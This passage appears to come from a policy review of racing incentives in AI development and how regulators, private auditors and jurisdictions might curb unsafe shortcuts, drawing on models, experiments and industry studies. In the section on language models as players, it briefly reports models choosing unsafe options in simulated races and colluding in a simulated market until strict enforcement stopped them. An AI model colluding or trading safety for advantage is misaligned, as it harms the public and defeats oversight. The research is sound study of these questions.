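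Leaving developers alone can be the best choice in the model even when the risk of disaster is 30 percent, because welfare here means only the developers' own earnings. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that hit every developer in the race. The thresholds for a short race stay the same, but this version still omits harm to outsiders. When the risk is 20 percent, two unsafe developers together earn 120 per round and two safe ones earn 100. If the unsafe pair's disasters harm outsiders by more than 20 per round on average, safety would be better overall. For a technology that could do great harm to outsiders, there may be little or no range of risk low enough to justify leaving developers alone.

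In a race lasting a million rounds, the prize hardly matters and developers compete for sales, which are worth 4 per round in the paper's example, while precautions cost 1. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round. With a 20 percent risk of disaster and a 50 percent chance of exposure, two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each. Safe practice spreads anyway, because an unsafe developer that is exposed loses its customers to its safe rival. If the chance of exposure fell to 10 percent, unsafe practice would spread and earnings would rise to about 1.6 each. Measured by earnings, strict monitoring does more harm than good in a long race with modest risks.

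The same monitoring would have little effect in a short race, because a developer loses at most 4 per round if exposed, while the prize is worth 100 per round. A regulator could influence a short race only by threatening the prize, as in the two-firm detection game, or the developer's speed.

### Rewards and penalties

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* lets developers in the short race change each other's speed. Some punish unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to collaborate. Others reward safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

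Even if punishing an unsafe rival means a safe developer must halt its own development too, its willingness to do so keeps the rival from collecting the prize, and safe development can prevail wherever the developers would be better off with it. But when punishment does little harm to the punisher and a lot to the rival, safe developers also drive out faster ones in races where the risk is low and speed is beneficial.

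Rewards help only if they give the recipient more speed than they take from the giver. For example, if unsafe developers have a speed of 1.5, and a reward takes 1.5 from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient, imitation favors developers that give rewards over unsafe ones at any risk above 44 percent. Without rewards, the threshold is 78 percent. Developers that give rewards remain rare, because safe developers that accept rewards without returning them do better. When the risk is low, rewards leave unsafe developers in place, so they do not suppress useful speed. The paper therefore favors rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties when a high risk is clear early, as with new aircraft or medical products.

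This advice only partly applies to regulators. A regulator isn't in the race, so offering incentives costs it money from its budget but doesn't slow it down. It would also still have to inspect developers to find out which ones deserved rewards.

### Licensed private regulators

In these models, a regulator needs to know how dangerous a technology is, how much time developers save by skipping precautions, and who is skipping them. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, doubt that governments can keep up with AI on public budgets. They propose that governments set goals and license private regulators to pursue them.

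For driverless cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate and license several private regulators, which could be businesses or nonprofits. Every car company would have to hire one of them but could switch to another. The private regulators would decide how to meet the goal. One might analyze data from its clients' cars, for example, and require changes when it found risky driving. They could also impose fines and demand audits. The government would check whether each regulator's clients met the goal, and could suspend or revoke the regulator's license if they didn't.

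Clark and Hadfield expect the chance of profit to draw engineers and investment into safety testing. They also think companies might give a private regulator data that they would withhold from a government, and officials could concentrate on 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The plan requires each private regulator to be independent of the companies it oversees, unlike delegation to the regulated firm.

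An auditing scheme for medical devices comes close to this design. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by a private organization that the manufacturer pays, and government officials audit the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth is evidence that manufacturers find the scheme convenient, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well it worked. They also want governments to set only the goals, whereas the scheme's standards can be highly prescriptive.

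#### Paying auditors to be vigilant

Private regulators need an incentive to find problems. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) adds private auditors to the race model of Han and colleagues. A thorough auditor catches 60 percent of unsafe companies but earns 1 unit less per client than a careless auditor, which catches none. Companies that are caught must develop at half the safe speed. Companies can see whether their auditor is thorough before they choose whether to develop safely, but the government cannot see this.

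Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep them thorough when thorough auditing deters companies from being unsafe. A thorough auditor then has no one to catch, so it earns no bounties but still bears the extra cost of 1 for being thorough. Auditors learn to be careless, and companies learn that they can be unsafe. Larger bounties don't help, because there are still none to collect when companies are deterred.

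Bova, Di Stefano and Han suggest paying auditors for every client and taking the money back if an auditor misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a thorough auditor whose clients behave safely keeps 0.2 after the extra cost of 1, while a careless auditor, whose clients behave unsafely, loses the whole payment. Thorough auditing is therefore worthwhile at any payment above 1. Some auditors still lapse in the simulations, because companies used to behaving safely may continue to do so for a while without supervision.

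The government must find the unsafe companies that auditors miss, and in the model it always does. If it found only half of them, a careless auditor would keep half of its payments on average, and the payment would have to be above 2 to make thoroughness worthwhile. At a payment of 1.2, thoroughness would be worthwhile only if the government found more than 83 percent. A government that hires private auditors therefore still needs a lot of capacity to find the companies they miss.

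*Both eyes open* also compares these auditors with a government regulator that catches the same share of unsafe companies. The government regulator reduces risk more because it is always thorough. But it also slows companies when the danger is too small to justify slowing them, whereas private auditors stop investing in thoroughness if it does not deter anyone. Private auditors are therefore better when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, but only if disasters mainly harm the companies themselves. The paper finds that when the harm to others is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern, which removes the main argument against the government regulator.

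### Does rivalry between regulators restart the race?

The auditors in that model do not compete for clients, as the paper acknowledges. It predicts that in a real market, AI companies would pay more to auditors they thought would judge them favorably.

Suppose a month's lead is worth $2 million to a developer. An auditor that skips three months of tests saves the developer $6 million, so the developer would pay up to that much extra for it. If the government has a 10 percent chance of noticing, and would then revoke the auditor's license, worth $100 million, the auditor expects to lose $10 million and should refuse. But if the race intensifies until a month's lead is worth $6 million, the developer can offer up to $18 million, which is more than the auditor expects to lose. A developer that can switch auditors needs only one that will accept, so stricter auditors lose business and auditors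 start to compete on leniency.

Clark and Hadfield propose that private regulators compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, because each must meet the government's goals to keep its license. They warn that without strong oversight, regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. Their main example is the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies issuing the securities paid for the ratings, and the US government used the ratings in its own rules but did little to check them. Financial regulation relied on the ratings so heavily that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hard to believe.

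Whether the license can hold quality steady depends on how quickly bad results appear. A government can compare accident rates among thousands of cars within months, but catastrophes are too rare to compare this way. If one auditor's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 1 percent chance, the first group has about a 99 percent chance of getting through a decade without one, and the second has about a 90 percent chance. The government would have to judge the auditors' methods instead of their results, which requires the expertise it hoped the auditors would provide.

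The small number of frontier developers is also a problem. Clark and Hadfield note that two or three companies may not provide enough business to support several regulators. If there is only one regulator, companies can't shop for leniency, but the government also can't easily revoke that regulator's license. In simulations by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, cutting the number of AI companies from 50 to 10 reduced the benefits of paying auditors, but cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference.

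The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed private verifiers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill, noting that drug companies do not have the final say on whether their own trial results are good enough. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under this and similar plans, developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. The paper proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it assessed a developer carelessly. This gives the insurer a better incentive to assess carefully than a fee would, but only for accidents it can afford to cover. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so it has less reason to care about the difference between an accident that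 would bankrupt it and a far worse one.

Some versions of the plan are voluntary. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the nonprofit Fathom, sets out one in which companies opt in to verification to gain public trust and legal clarity. A developer that valued speed more than these benefits could stay out, so this version would not bind all developers.

### Competition between jurisdictions

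Countries can compete for developers much as private regulators compete for clients. Suppose a country could attract an AI laboratory worth $10 billion a year in wages and taxes by loosening its safety rules, but doing so would add $100 billion a year to the expected harm worldwide. If the country bore 5 percent of the harm, it would lose $5 billion and gain $10 billion, so it would loosen its rules even though the world would be much worse off. If other countries did the same, the laboratory might have no reason to move, and every country would be left with weaker rules. This argument for a race to the bottom in standards rests on the same hazard externality that leads laboratories to hurry in Gan's model.

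Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how companies can encourage the slide toward weaker regulation. A company that moves to avoid a rule saves money and can share the savings with its new host country through jobs and exports. Their example is Ireland, which promoted its low taxes and light regulation inside the European Union. As technology companies settled there, Ireland had more reason to accommodate them, while other EU countries bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched some of Ireland's incentives.

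Digital products make it easier to avoid a jurisdiction's rules by operating elsewhere, because a company can supply software from almost anywhere, while customs officers can stop a car at a port. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allows fair use, and so avoided European copyright liability for the scanning even though Europeans could use the service.

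Strict rules in a large market can raise standards elsewhere, because a developer can move its offices more easily than its customers. A rule that covers everything sold in that market also applies to foreign companies. If making a second version for other countries costs more than it saves, companies will sell the version that meets the stricter rule everywhere. This is one form of the "Brussels effect", named for the EU's influence on rules abroad.

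Governments can reinforce this by applying their laws to conduct abroad. Competition authorities in the United States and the EU, for example, prosecute price-fixing agreements made in other countries if they raise prices at home. But Bach and Newman found that a large market isn't enough without the capacity to enforce its rules. Enforcement is also harder when the evidence is in another country.

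Racing can weaken a large market's tendency to raise safety standards in other countries. Suppose a large market requires three months of safety tests, and maintaining a separate version for countries without that requirement would cost a developer $10 million. If a month's lead in those countries is worth $2 million, releasing an untested version there would gain $6 million, less than the separate version costs, so the developer tests first and releases one version everywhere. If a month's lead is worth $6 million, the early release gains $18 million, so the developer releases the untested version there, and the large market's unchanged rule no longer protects people in those countries.

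Regulatory competition is more likely to loosen rules on developing AI than rules on selling it. A government can apply a product standard to anything sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, but it can limit research only in laboratories within its jurisdiction.

Stricter rules can also serve to protect domestic companies rather than improve safety. Lancieri and colleagues point out that these companies can capture a regulator to keep foreign rivals out. They expect that neither the United States nor the European Union will manage to impose its AI rules on the world, because other countries have too much at stake to accept them. They predict fragmented rules with occasional bursts of cooperation, and expect some countries to accept worse AI models at home in exchange for a stronger position relative to their rivals. Their argument draws on selected cases from copyright, privacy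 and competition law, so it is better at explaining how standards could become stricter or looser than at establishing which is more common.

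## Laboratory experiments and simulated races

Formal models assume that developers calculate their best choice or copy whoever earns more. Experiments can test whether people behave that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a race much like the one Han and colleagues had simulated.

### A race between paired strangers

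Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company racing one anonymous rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose to develop safely, which moved them 1 step, or unsafely, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Two unsafe players earned 2 units each per round and two safe players earned 1 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so players never knew when it would stop. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

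The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had acted unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only the winner risked a setback, and it harmed nobody else, so for the players it worked much like a regulator that sometimes voids the winner's prize.

The table compares people's choices with their expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

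| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after the first round | Earnings if both are always safe | Earnings if both are always unsafe | Earnings from one unsafe move against an always-safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. The samples were large enough to make a difference of more than about seven percentage points unlikely, but not to rule out a smaller one. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

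The payoffs help explain the first failure. A single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who was always safe, and in a nine-round race it carried only a ninth of the maximum risk. Raising that maximum from 60 to 90 percent reduced the move's value by about 4 units, or 7 pence. Even for players who made the same choice in every round, the best reply at either maximum was to match the rival, as in the two-firm game when the detection probability was between 31 and 55 percent. The higher risk therefore did not make safe play the best reply to a rival who was always unsafe.

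The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent was unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than the others. This suggests that private costs do matter when they start out very low. But the researchers added that group after seeing how the first players behaved, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

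### Copying rivals and falling behind

After their predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onward. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of an unsafe choice. A positive coefficient means that unsafe choices were more likely. The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong if there were no association.

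| | Controlling for the player's first choice | Without that control | Preregistered form of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe last round, player was safe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Player was one step further ahead, both were safe last round | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The finding that players copy a rival's unsafe move is the firmer result. A coefficient of 0.607 would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 65 percent. The preregistered analysis, which lets each pair have its own baseline level of unsafe play, would raise it to only 57 percent. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalyzed the same data and obtained nearly identical coefficients for the main analysis.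 This rules out a calculation error but does not add evidence from a new experiment.

The evidence that trailing players took more risk is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect is barely significant at the usual p = 0.05 threshold in one version of the analysis and not significant in the others. This estimate is for rounds after both players had chosen safely. After a player's own unsafe move, the coefficients instead suggest that players were slightly more likely to be unsafe when ahead. A simpler analysis that combines all these situations shows no clear effect of falling behind.

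Third, players who began unsafely tended to remain more unsafe, though the coefficient (0.217) falls just short of statistical significance. All the measured circumstances together explain little of the variation in people's choices.

These results suggest that regulators may achieve less by increasing the losses developers bear from their own risk-taking than by changing what developers see their rivals do. If one company's shortcut prompts others to follow, stopping it early could prevent several more. Publishing evidence that rivals comply might help for the same reason, which would fit Thornton and colleagues' finding that penalties reassure firms that already obey the law.

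But this is an inference, because the experiment had no regulator. It also never varied what players could see. After each round, everyone learned the rival's move, progress and accumulated risk. The researchers set the private risk but only observed how rivals behaved. They caution that a player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the coefficients do not isolate the effect of one unsafe move. Pairing people with a programmed rival that chose unsafe moves at random would be a better test.

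### Audits and fines in contests

Other experiments include enforcement, though they study cheating in contests rather than safety in technology races. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, grouped 248 people at the University of Adelaide's economics laboratory into teams of a contestant and a manager. Each team faced the same opponents for 20 rounds. Contestants paid for effort to win a larger share of a 90-unit prize, and cheating doubled the effect of that effort. The contestant kept two-thirds of the team's winnings and the manager the rest.

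Both team members said whether they wanted to cheat, and the computer carried out one of their choices at random. An audit caught cheating teams 25 percent of the time. The fine was 55 or 65 units, and either the contestant paid all of it or the manager paid a third.

| Fine and who paid it | Contestants choosing to cheat | Managers choosing to cheat | All choices to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, contestant alone | 45% | 80% | 62% |
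| 65, contestant alone | 42% | 80% | 61% |
| 55, shared | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 65, shared | 50% | 56% | 53% |

Sharing the fine made managers more careful but contestants less careful. These effects cancelled out at the lower fine, but sharing the higher fine reduced cheating. The reduction was about 11 percentage points in the last ten rounds, with a p-value of 0.073, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

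Having to pay any of the fine influenced managers more than the exact amount did. Cheating gained a manager 5 units on average, while paying a third of the fine cost an expected 5.4 units when the fine was higher and 4.6 when it was lower. Managers maximizing their expected earnings would therefore never have cheated under the higher fine and always have cheated under the lower one. Instead, they cheated at similar rates under both, and much less than managers who paid nothing. Contestants who bore the whole fine chose to cheat more than 40 percent of the time, although never cheating would have maximized their expected earnings.

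Wu and Bayer later tried a fine of 40. When only the contestant paid it, 58 percent of choices were to cheat, slightly fewer than at the higher fines. A fine more than 50 percent higher therefore brought no visible improvement. The chance of an audit was always 25 percent, so the experiment did not test whether more frequent audits would have worked better.

*Sabotage and Deterrence Incentive in Tournament* addresses that question with a tournament that paid players by rank and let them sabotage one another. Penalties reduced sabotage, and raising the chance of inspection reduced it more than raising the penalty did, even when the expected punishment was the same. For instance, a 10 percent chance of losing 40 units and a 40 percent chance of losing 10 both mean an average loss of 4 units, but the finding suggests that the second would deter more people. This favors regulatory capacity over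 harsh statutory penalties, because catching more violators takes inspectors, while a legislature can raise a fine by amending a law.

In the repeated tournaments of *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a larger gap between the winner's and loser's pay led to more effort and more sabotage. This supports the basic premise about racing, that a larger reward for winning increases misconduct as well as work. People sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage". The race experiment labelled its options "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", which may have restrained players in a similar way.

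### Language models as players

Researchers can also give the roles in a race to large language models, the kind of AI system that powers chatbots. This is cheaper than recruiting people and allows many more variations. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had models play a user, a developer and a regulator. The developer could save 0.5 by skipping safety but would lose 1.5 if the regulator was strict. Being strict lowered the regulator's payoff by either 0.5 or 5, but the regulator earned a reward for catching an unsafe developer.

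The results depended heavily on which model played, as Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge. When users knew the regulator's reputation and the game lasted one round, OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to produce trusting users, safe developers and strict regulators. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, mostly produced distrustful users, unsafe developers and lenient regulators under the same payoffs. When users did not know the reputation and regulation was expensive, Mistral Large produced more trusting users than GPT-4o. The game has only one developer, so it cannot test how developers behave in a race.

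Pham and colleagues had language models play the race designed by Fernández Domingos and Han. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Some models reacted to risk far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose the unsafe option nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Each model also tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while the human participants varied widely, so a hundred runs of one model give much less information than a hundred people.

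Small changes to the instructions could affect play more than the game itself did. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, the most and least risk-seeking differed by about 5 points, which could have been chance. An experimenter who assigns personalities to simulated companies may therefore be deciding the result in advance.

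A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules of the race correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. More capable models should make fewer such errors, but that would not make them behave like company boards.

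Some simulations include enforcement or several competitors. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes work by Syrnikov and colleagues in which only strict enforcement curbed collusion between language models in a simulated market. It notes that such studies often have just two firms and fixed rules of interaction. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a larger world with six AI companies, a regulator, investors and 51 groups of customers. The regulator sees test scores, accidents and news reports but not what the companies' systems can actually do, which is a realistic limit. However, the study varied whether companies could see the tests in advance and did not vary enforcement. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions, and the same applies to most of this work.

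### Policy games

People with relevant expertise can play the roles instead. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that began in 2018, participants run governments, such as the United States and China, and AI companies, such as Alphabet and Baidu, as they compete to build radically transformative AI. Unlike participants in the race experiment, who have only two buttons, players can negotiate, form alliances and change their plans. A policy that looks sound may prompt responses its designers had not considered, and a game is an inexpensive way to discover them.

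Such games are weaker evidence about how often an outcome would occur. The published lessons from Intelligence Rising are three senior facilitators' reflections on 43 games, with no matched set of games that differed only in the regulator. The designers also have to decide in advance how fast the technology advances and how well each policy works, so a treaty's success in the game may reflect their assumptions about treaties. Players risk neither money nor their jobs, and they may act out what they have read about AI races.

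### From small stakes to firms

Participants in the race experiment received £2 and could earn a bonus of up to £5. Participants in Adelaide earned an average of 26 Australian dollars. Both sums are far smaller than the billions a company might gain or lose. Larger stakes could make people calculate more carefully, but they also make winning more tempting, so it is unclear in which direction small stakes distort the results.

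Companies also decide differently from individuals. They have lawyers, investors and reputations that outlast a twenty-round game, and the person who gains from a shortcut may not be the one who bears the consequences. Wu and Bayer's teams reproduce a little of this, so their managers are a better guide to how executives behave than a lone online player is. Still, the share of players who cheated or chose "UNSAFE" does not show how often companies skip safety tests.

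Comparisons within an experiment carry over to conditions outside the laboratory better than such rates do. If people respond more to the chance of inspection than to the size of a fine when both are clearly stated, it is reasonable to suspect that companies might too, and to look for the same pattern in real industries. The race experiment also makes it plausible that unsafe conduct spreads between rivals who are not especially drawn to risk.

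None of these participants could lobby the auditor, hire the inspectors away or move to a country with weaker rules. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how racing affects regulators. A future experiment could give participants some of those options, along with a common rule and a randomly varied chance of inspection. With a prize of £2 per race, it would not cost much to run.

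## Measured effects in regulated industries

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and teams compete to publish a given shape first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing such a race cuts a team's citations by 21 percent and lowers its chances of publishing in a top journal. Losing teams still keep much of the credit, so the extra reward for finishing first is smaller than in most formal models.

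### Racing and the quality of research

Even this reward seems to lower the quality of the work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where teams deposit the structures they solve. The archive records objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can resolve.

Because Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared, they used features a team would know before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations a structure would receive. They call this prediction the structure's potential. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and industry laboratories, those with high potential (the 90th percentile) were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those with low potential (the 10th percentile). High-potential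 structures also took about two and a half months less to complete and scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, whose public funders pay them to map a wide range of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins' potential rose, but less steeply. If difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, subtracting the structural-genomics groups' decline from the ordinary laboratories' decline gives the effect of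 competition.

| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months | 0.7 |
| The same gap, minus the gap in structural-genomics groups | More than 4 months | 0.4 |
| Human proteins, which attract more races, against other proteins | 2 months | 0.2 |

The main weakness in Hill and Stein's evidence is that structures from actual races were not measurably worse than others, although teams in a race finished about five months sooner. Hill and Stein answer that teams rush because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists. Their survey of 309 structural biologists supports this. Respondents put the chance of a rival at 57 percent for a project of medium importance and 72 percent for an important one, whereas only about 8 percent of the structures in the archive were in a recorded race. The answer is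 reasonable, but it means that the main result depends on a project's potential being a good proxy for how much its team fears a rival.

In an experiment that was also part of the survey, biologists who imagined that they almost certainly had a rival said they would submit after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined that a rival was unlikely. The first group planned only 3.4 percent less quality control. Researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers. However, fewer than one in ten of those invited completed the survey, and people may not do what they say.

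Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing by solving the same protein structures again. The first improved structure took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The delay matters for drug design because about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too coarse to use for it. Later improvements could not undo the damage if the first version of a technology caused a disaster.

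Structural biologists once had a custom that limited racing. When a laboratory announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, the most uncertain step in determining its structure, others usually left that laboratory to complete the work. No one enforced the custom, and it broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. Some journals have since tried to reduce the reward for being first by promising to treat papers that were beaten to publication the same as novel ones.

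The structures in the study date from 2018 or earlier. In July 2021, the AI system AlphaFold gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*), so races in the field may look different now.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

New York's vehicle emissions program delegates testing to private garages. The state licenses the garages and fixes the price of a test, so they can compete for customers by being lenient but not by charging less. A driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When a driver leaves, the garage also loses repair work worth far more than the test.

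*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for neighborhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93 percent, so about 7,000 of every 100,000 cars failed, and one more rival turned 70 to 90 of those failures into passes. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

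These differences are small, and they could arise without cheating if garages in crowded areas see cleaner cars. The best evidence of cheating comes from a rule that differs by model year. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before a test, but doing so also resets the car's internal checks, which then take many miles of driving to complete. New York allowed two incomplete checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, which made this kind of cheating much harder. Each additional competing garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Competition therefore led to cheating where it was easy, and the stricter limit largely prevented it.

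Garages in their first year, which had few loyal customers, responded most strongly to competition. Each rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. Rivals had no clear effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.

Bennett and colleagues also examined stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Nearby rivals did not make these stations more lenient, which fits the explanation. But the estimates imply that each nearby rival lowered these stations' pass rate by about 0.8 points, when it should have had no effect. The study's main weakness is that crowded areas apparently differ in ways its adjustments miss.

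New York had some capacity to police its inspectors. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, including at least one at every garage, and revoked or suspended the licenses of 175, under 2 percent of all garages. Leniency continued despite the audits, but the study did not compare more and less frequent audits, so it cannot show how many would have been enough to stop it. Competition also explains only part of the problem. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

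A stricter limit does little when inspectors manipulate test results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars that should have been at risk of failing under the new limits passed as soon as the limits took effect. Repairs could hardly have spread that fast, so many of these cars probably passed without any reduction in their emissions.

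The New York garages are a reason for caution about proposals for licensed private regulators, because AI companies could also switch to a more lenient one. But the comparison is imperfect, because the garages were competing for repeat customers and the drivers were not racing each other for a prize.

### The same rules under two supervisors

American banking allows a comparison between regulators who apply identical rules to the same firm. A bank with a state charter answers to its state's supervisor and to a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under the Riegle Act of 1994, the two take turns examining many of these banks every 12 or 18 months. The timetable does not depend on a bank's health, so neither supervisor should consistently find the bank in worse condition than the other does.

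*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, which leave the most room for judgment.

In response to federal supervision, the banks reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their assets, and their profits fell. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners arrived, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as banks preparing their books for a tougher inspection. In states where the gap between supervisors was wider, more banks failed and more were unable to repay the government aid they received during the 2008 financial crisis.

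The rules were the same, so their stringency cannot explain the gap. Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment mattered most, which suggests that state supervisors went easier on banks to protect the local economy. Shortages of money and skilled staff also made supervisors more lenient, although they say in the published version that resources explain the gap only "to some extent". They found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. An agency can therefore have enough examiners and still be reluctant to act, so regulatory capacity includes independence from local economic pressure as well as expertise.

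Adding a second regulator does not necessarily make supervision stricter. Before the Riegle Act, federal and state supervisors both examined a bank in every period. Supervision became more lenient once they began to alternate, because the tougher supervisor was absent half the time. Banks may also have responded to the difference in strictness between the two supervisors. Their decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to the size of that difference there, which is consistent with regulators competing for banks.

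The study's chief weakness is that it has no independent measure of the rating each bank deserved, so it can't establish whether tougher supervisors were more accurate or merely harsher. The association with bank failures suggests they were more accurate, but it comes from comparing states whose economies differed in other ways. The sample also leaves out many of the biggest institutions, since state-chartered banks made up about 80 percent of commercial banks but held only 38 percent of the assets. State supervisors had an interest in the result, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), commented on an early draft. At the time, two of the study's four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks, part of the system whose supervisors appeared tougher in the study.

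### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and the plants traditionally chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher.

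The economists then ran a two-year trial that changed the auditors' incentives for a randomly chosen group of plants. Each of these plants had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, so no plant could reward a favorable report. A separate team remeasured some of the emissions to check the auditors' figures, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Other plants stayed under the old system.

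Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The second result matters more, because honest reports would have little value if plants ignored them.

The Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence in this section that better inspection changes what firms do. Plants were randomly assigned to the new system and all faced the same legal limits, so neither the choice of plants nor the strictness of the limits can explain the difference. The trial also supports the design of Bova, Di Stefano and Han. In their model, private auditors stay thorough only if the government can find what they miss, which repeat measurements made possible in Gujarat.

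The trial's main weakness is that it tested several changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement would have been enough alone. An agency with little money would want to know which to fund first. The reform also depended on someone being able to measure emissions a second time. Checking an auditor's judgment that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe would be much harder. Finally, the plants stood to save the cost of pollution controls, which may be a weaker temptation than the chance to win a market.

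### A longer wait for the first entrant

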